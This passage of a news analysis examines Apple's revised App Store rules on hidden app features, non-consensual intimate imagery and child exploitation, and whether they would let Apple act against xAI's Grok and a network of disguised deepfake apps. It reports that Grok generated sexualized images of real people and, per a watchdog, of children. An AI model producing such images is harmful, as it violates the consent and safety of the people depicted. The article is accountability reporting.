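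Apple still doesn't say how well safeguards must work to be "adequate", so a developer can't tell whether blocking 90% of abusive requests is enough.

The rule on hidden features, 2.5.19, mostly restates existing policy. Apple itself says the rule "clarifies" a longstanding policy, and Sherman said the October changes might be "empty talk" because Apple already banned these apps. The penalty Apple stated in April was stricter. In its introduction to the guidelines that month, Apple wrote that developers who tried to trick the review process "will be expelled" from its developer program, but in its October announcement it wrote only that they are "subject to" removal. A separate rule may still be useful because Apple can cite it when an app changes after approval.

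With the change to Section 5, Apple now says explicitly that it will keep apps that facilitate the exploitation of children out of rival marketplaces as well as its own store. In its announcement, Apple does not threaten to do the same to apps that undress adults.

The October rules did little about inaccurate age ratings. Since 16 November, Apple has also asked developers whether their apps include a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content, and it gives apps that do a minimum rating of 18. The ratings still depend on developers answering honestly, and neither of Apple's two new rating questions covers whether an app can undress people in photos.

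### A network of 400 apps

The first serious test of the new rule on hidden features came about two weeks later, when WIRED reported on more than 400 linked apps disguised as harmless ones. Once approved, the apps unlocked tools for making sexual and violent deepfakes, according to Komando's (2026) summary of the investigation, *400 harmless-looking apps were hiding deepfake tools*.

Apple then removed 19 apps. It isn't clear what share of the network's apps in its store this was, because the total of 400 also covered Google's store and may have included apps Apple was no longer offering.

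A stricter rule alone won't catch apps like these. Apple would have to recheck apps after approval, from ordinary customers' phones and without identifying itself. It could also look for developers who share servers, payment details or code. If Apple had connected the apps in the network, finding one could have led it to the others.

Senators Wyden, Markey and Luján sent new letters to Apple, Google and Meta on 18 November, questioning whether the stores could "identify repeat offenders" and "disrupt coordinated networks", according to Wyden. They cited research showing that nudify apps advertised on Meta's services had earned more than $100 million. Developers advertised these apps on Meta as sexual image generators but presented them to the app stores as something harmless, so Apple could have found at least some of them by checking Meta's ads.

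### What the new rules mean for Grok

Guideline 2.5.19 is a poor fit for Grok because the app's image generator was never hidden. To use this rule, Apple would have to find that xAI had added a feature after approval without showing it to reviewers, such as a new mode for making nudes. If xAI only loosened a filter on its servers, the case would be much less clear, because a weaker filter isn't obviously a new feature. Apple would also need to know how Grok behaved when it was approved, so it has good reason to keep careful records of its tests.

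Guideline 1.2 gives Apple a much better basis for acting. Apple would have to find that the iPhone app still makes intimate images of real people without their consent, and that xAI either had inadequate safeguards or had failed to fix the problem after a warning.

No public evidence quite meets that test. In June, WIRED found nude images of real people, but they came from Grok's website and might have been old. The Tech Transparency Project tested the iPhone app, which refused to undress anyone. In January, Reuters got Grok to make sexualized images of its reporters, but none showed full nudity, so Apple might not consider them intimate.

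Apple could determine fairly cheaply whether Grok still makes nudes by running a test like Reuters' every month, with photos of employees who volunteered and with both free and paid accounts. If Grok kept making them, Apple would have evidence of a violation, but if it refused nearly every time, xAI would have a good answer to the people who still want the app removed.

xAI might not get as much time to fix a second failure as it had in January. Since June, guideline 1.2 has allowed Apple to remove an app immediately for egregious or repeated behavior, and Apple has already found Grok in violation once. xAI could reply that Apple accepted its fixes, so the earlier case was closed. Apple hasn't said publicly whether an old violation counts.

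Apple's position on pornography may cause xAI more trouble than the new wording on consent. In its October announcement, Apple says its longstanding ban includes "apps that generate nudity or sexually explicit imagery". Musk has said that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults. If the iPhone app allows that, Apple could enforce the ban without identifying a real victim. It isn't clear whether the app does, because xAI could filter it more strictly than its website.

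The rule on child exploitation is the strictest. Apple says in the announcement that when it finds apps containing such material, "we remove them", and it doesn't mention a warning or a second chance. That is hard to reconcile with Apple keeping the Grok app in its store in January, when the Internet Watch Foundation said people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children. Apple may not have found such images in its own tests, or may have blamed the users rather than the app. If Apple found that the Grok app was making them now, it would have to remove the app or explain why it wasn't following its own announcement.

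Grok was still in Apple's and Google's stores on 3 December, according to Sherman. She treats this as proof that the companies are ignoring the problem, but Apple may have checked Grok again and found that it complied. Nothing public shows whether Apple has tested the app since January.

The three senators may soon be better able to find out. Sherman notes that the Democrats will take control of the Senate after the November elections. The majority party runs the committees, which can hold hearings and demand documents. The committees could ask Apple for the records of its Grok reviews, including the moderation plan it demanded from xAI and the tests behind its finding that Grok had "substantially improved".
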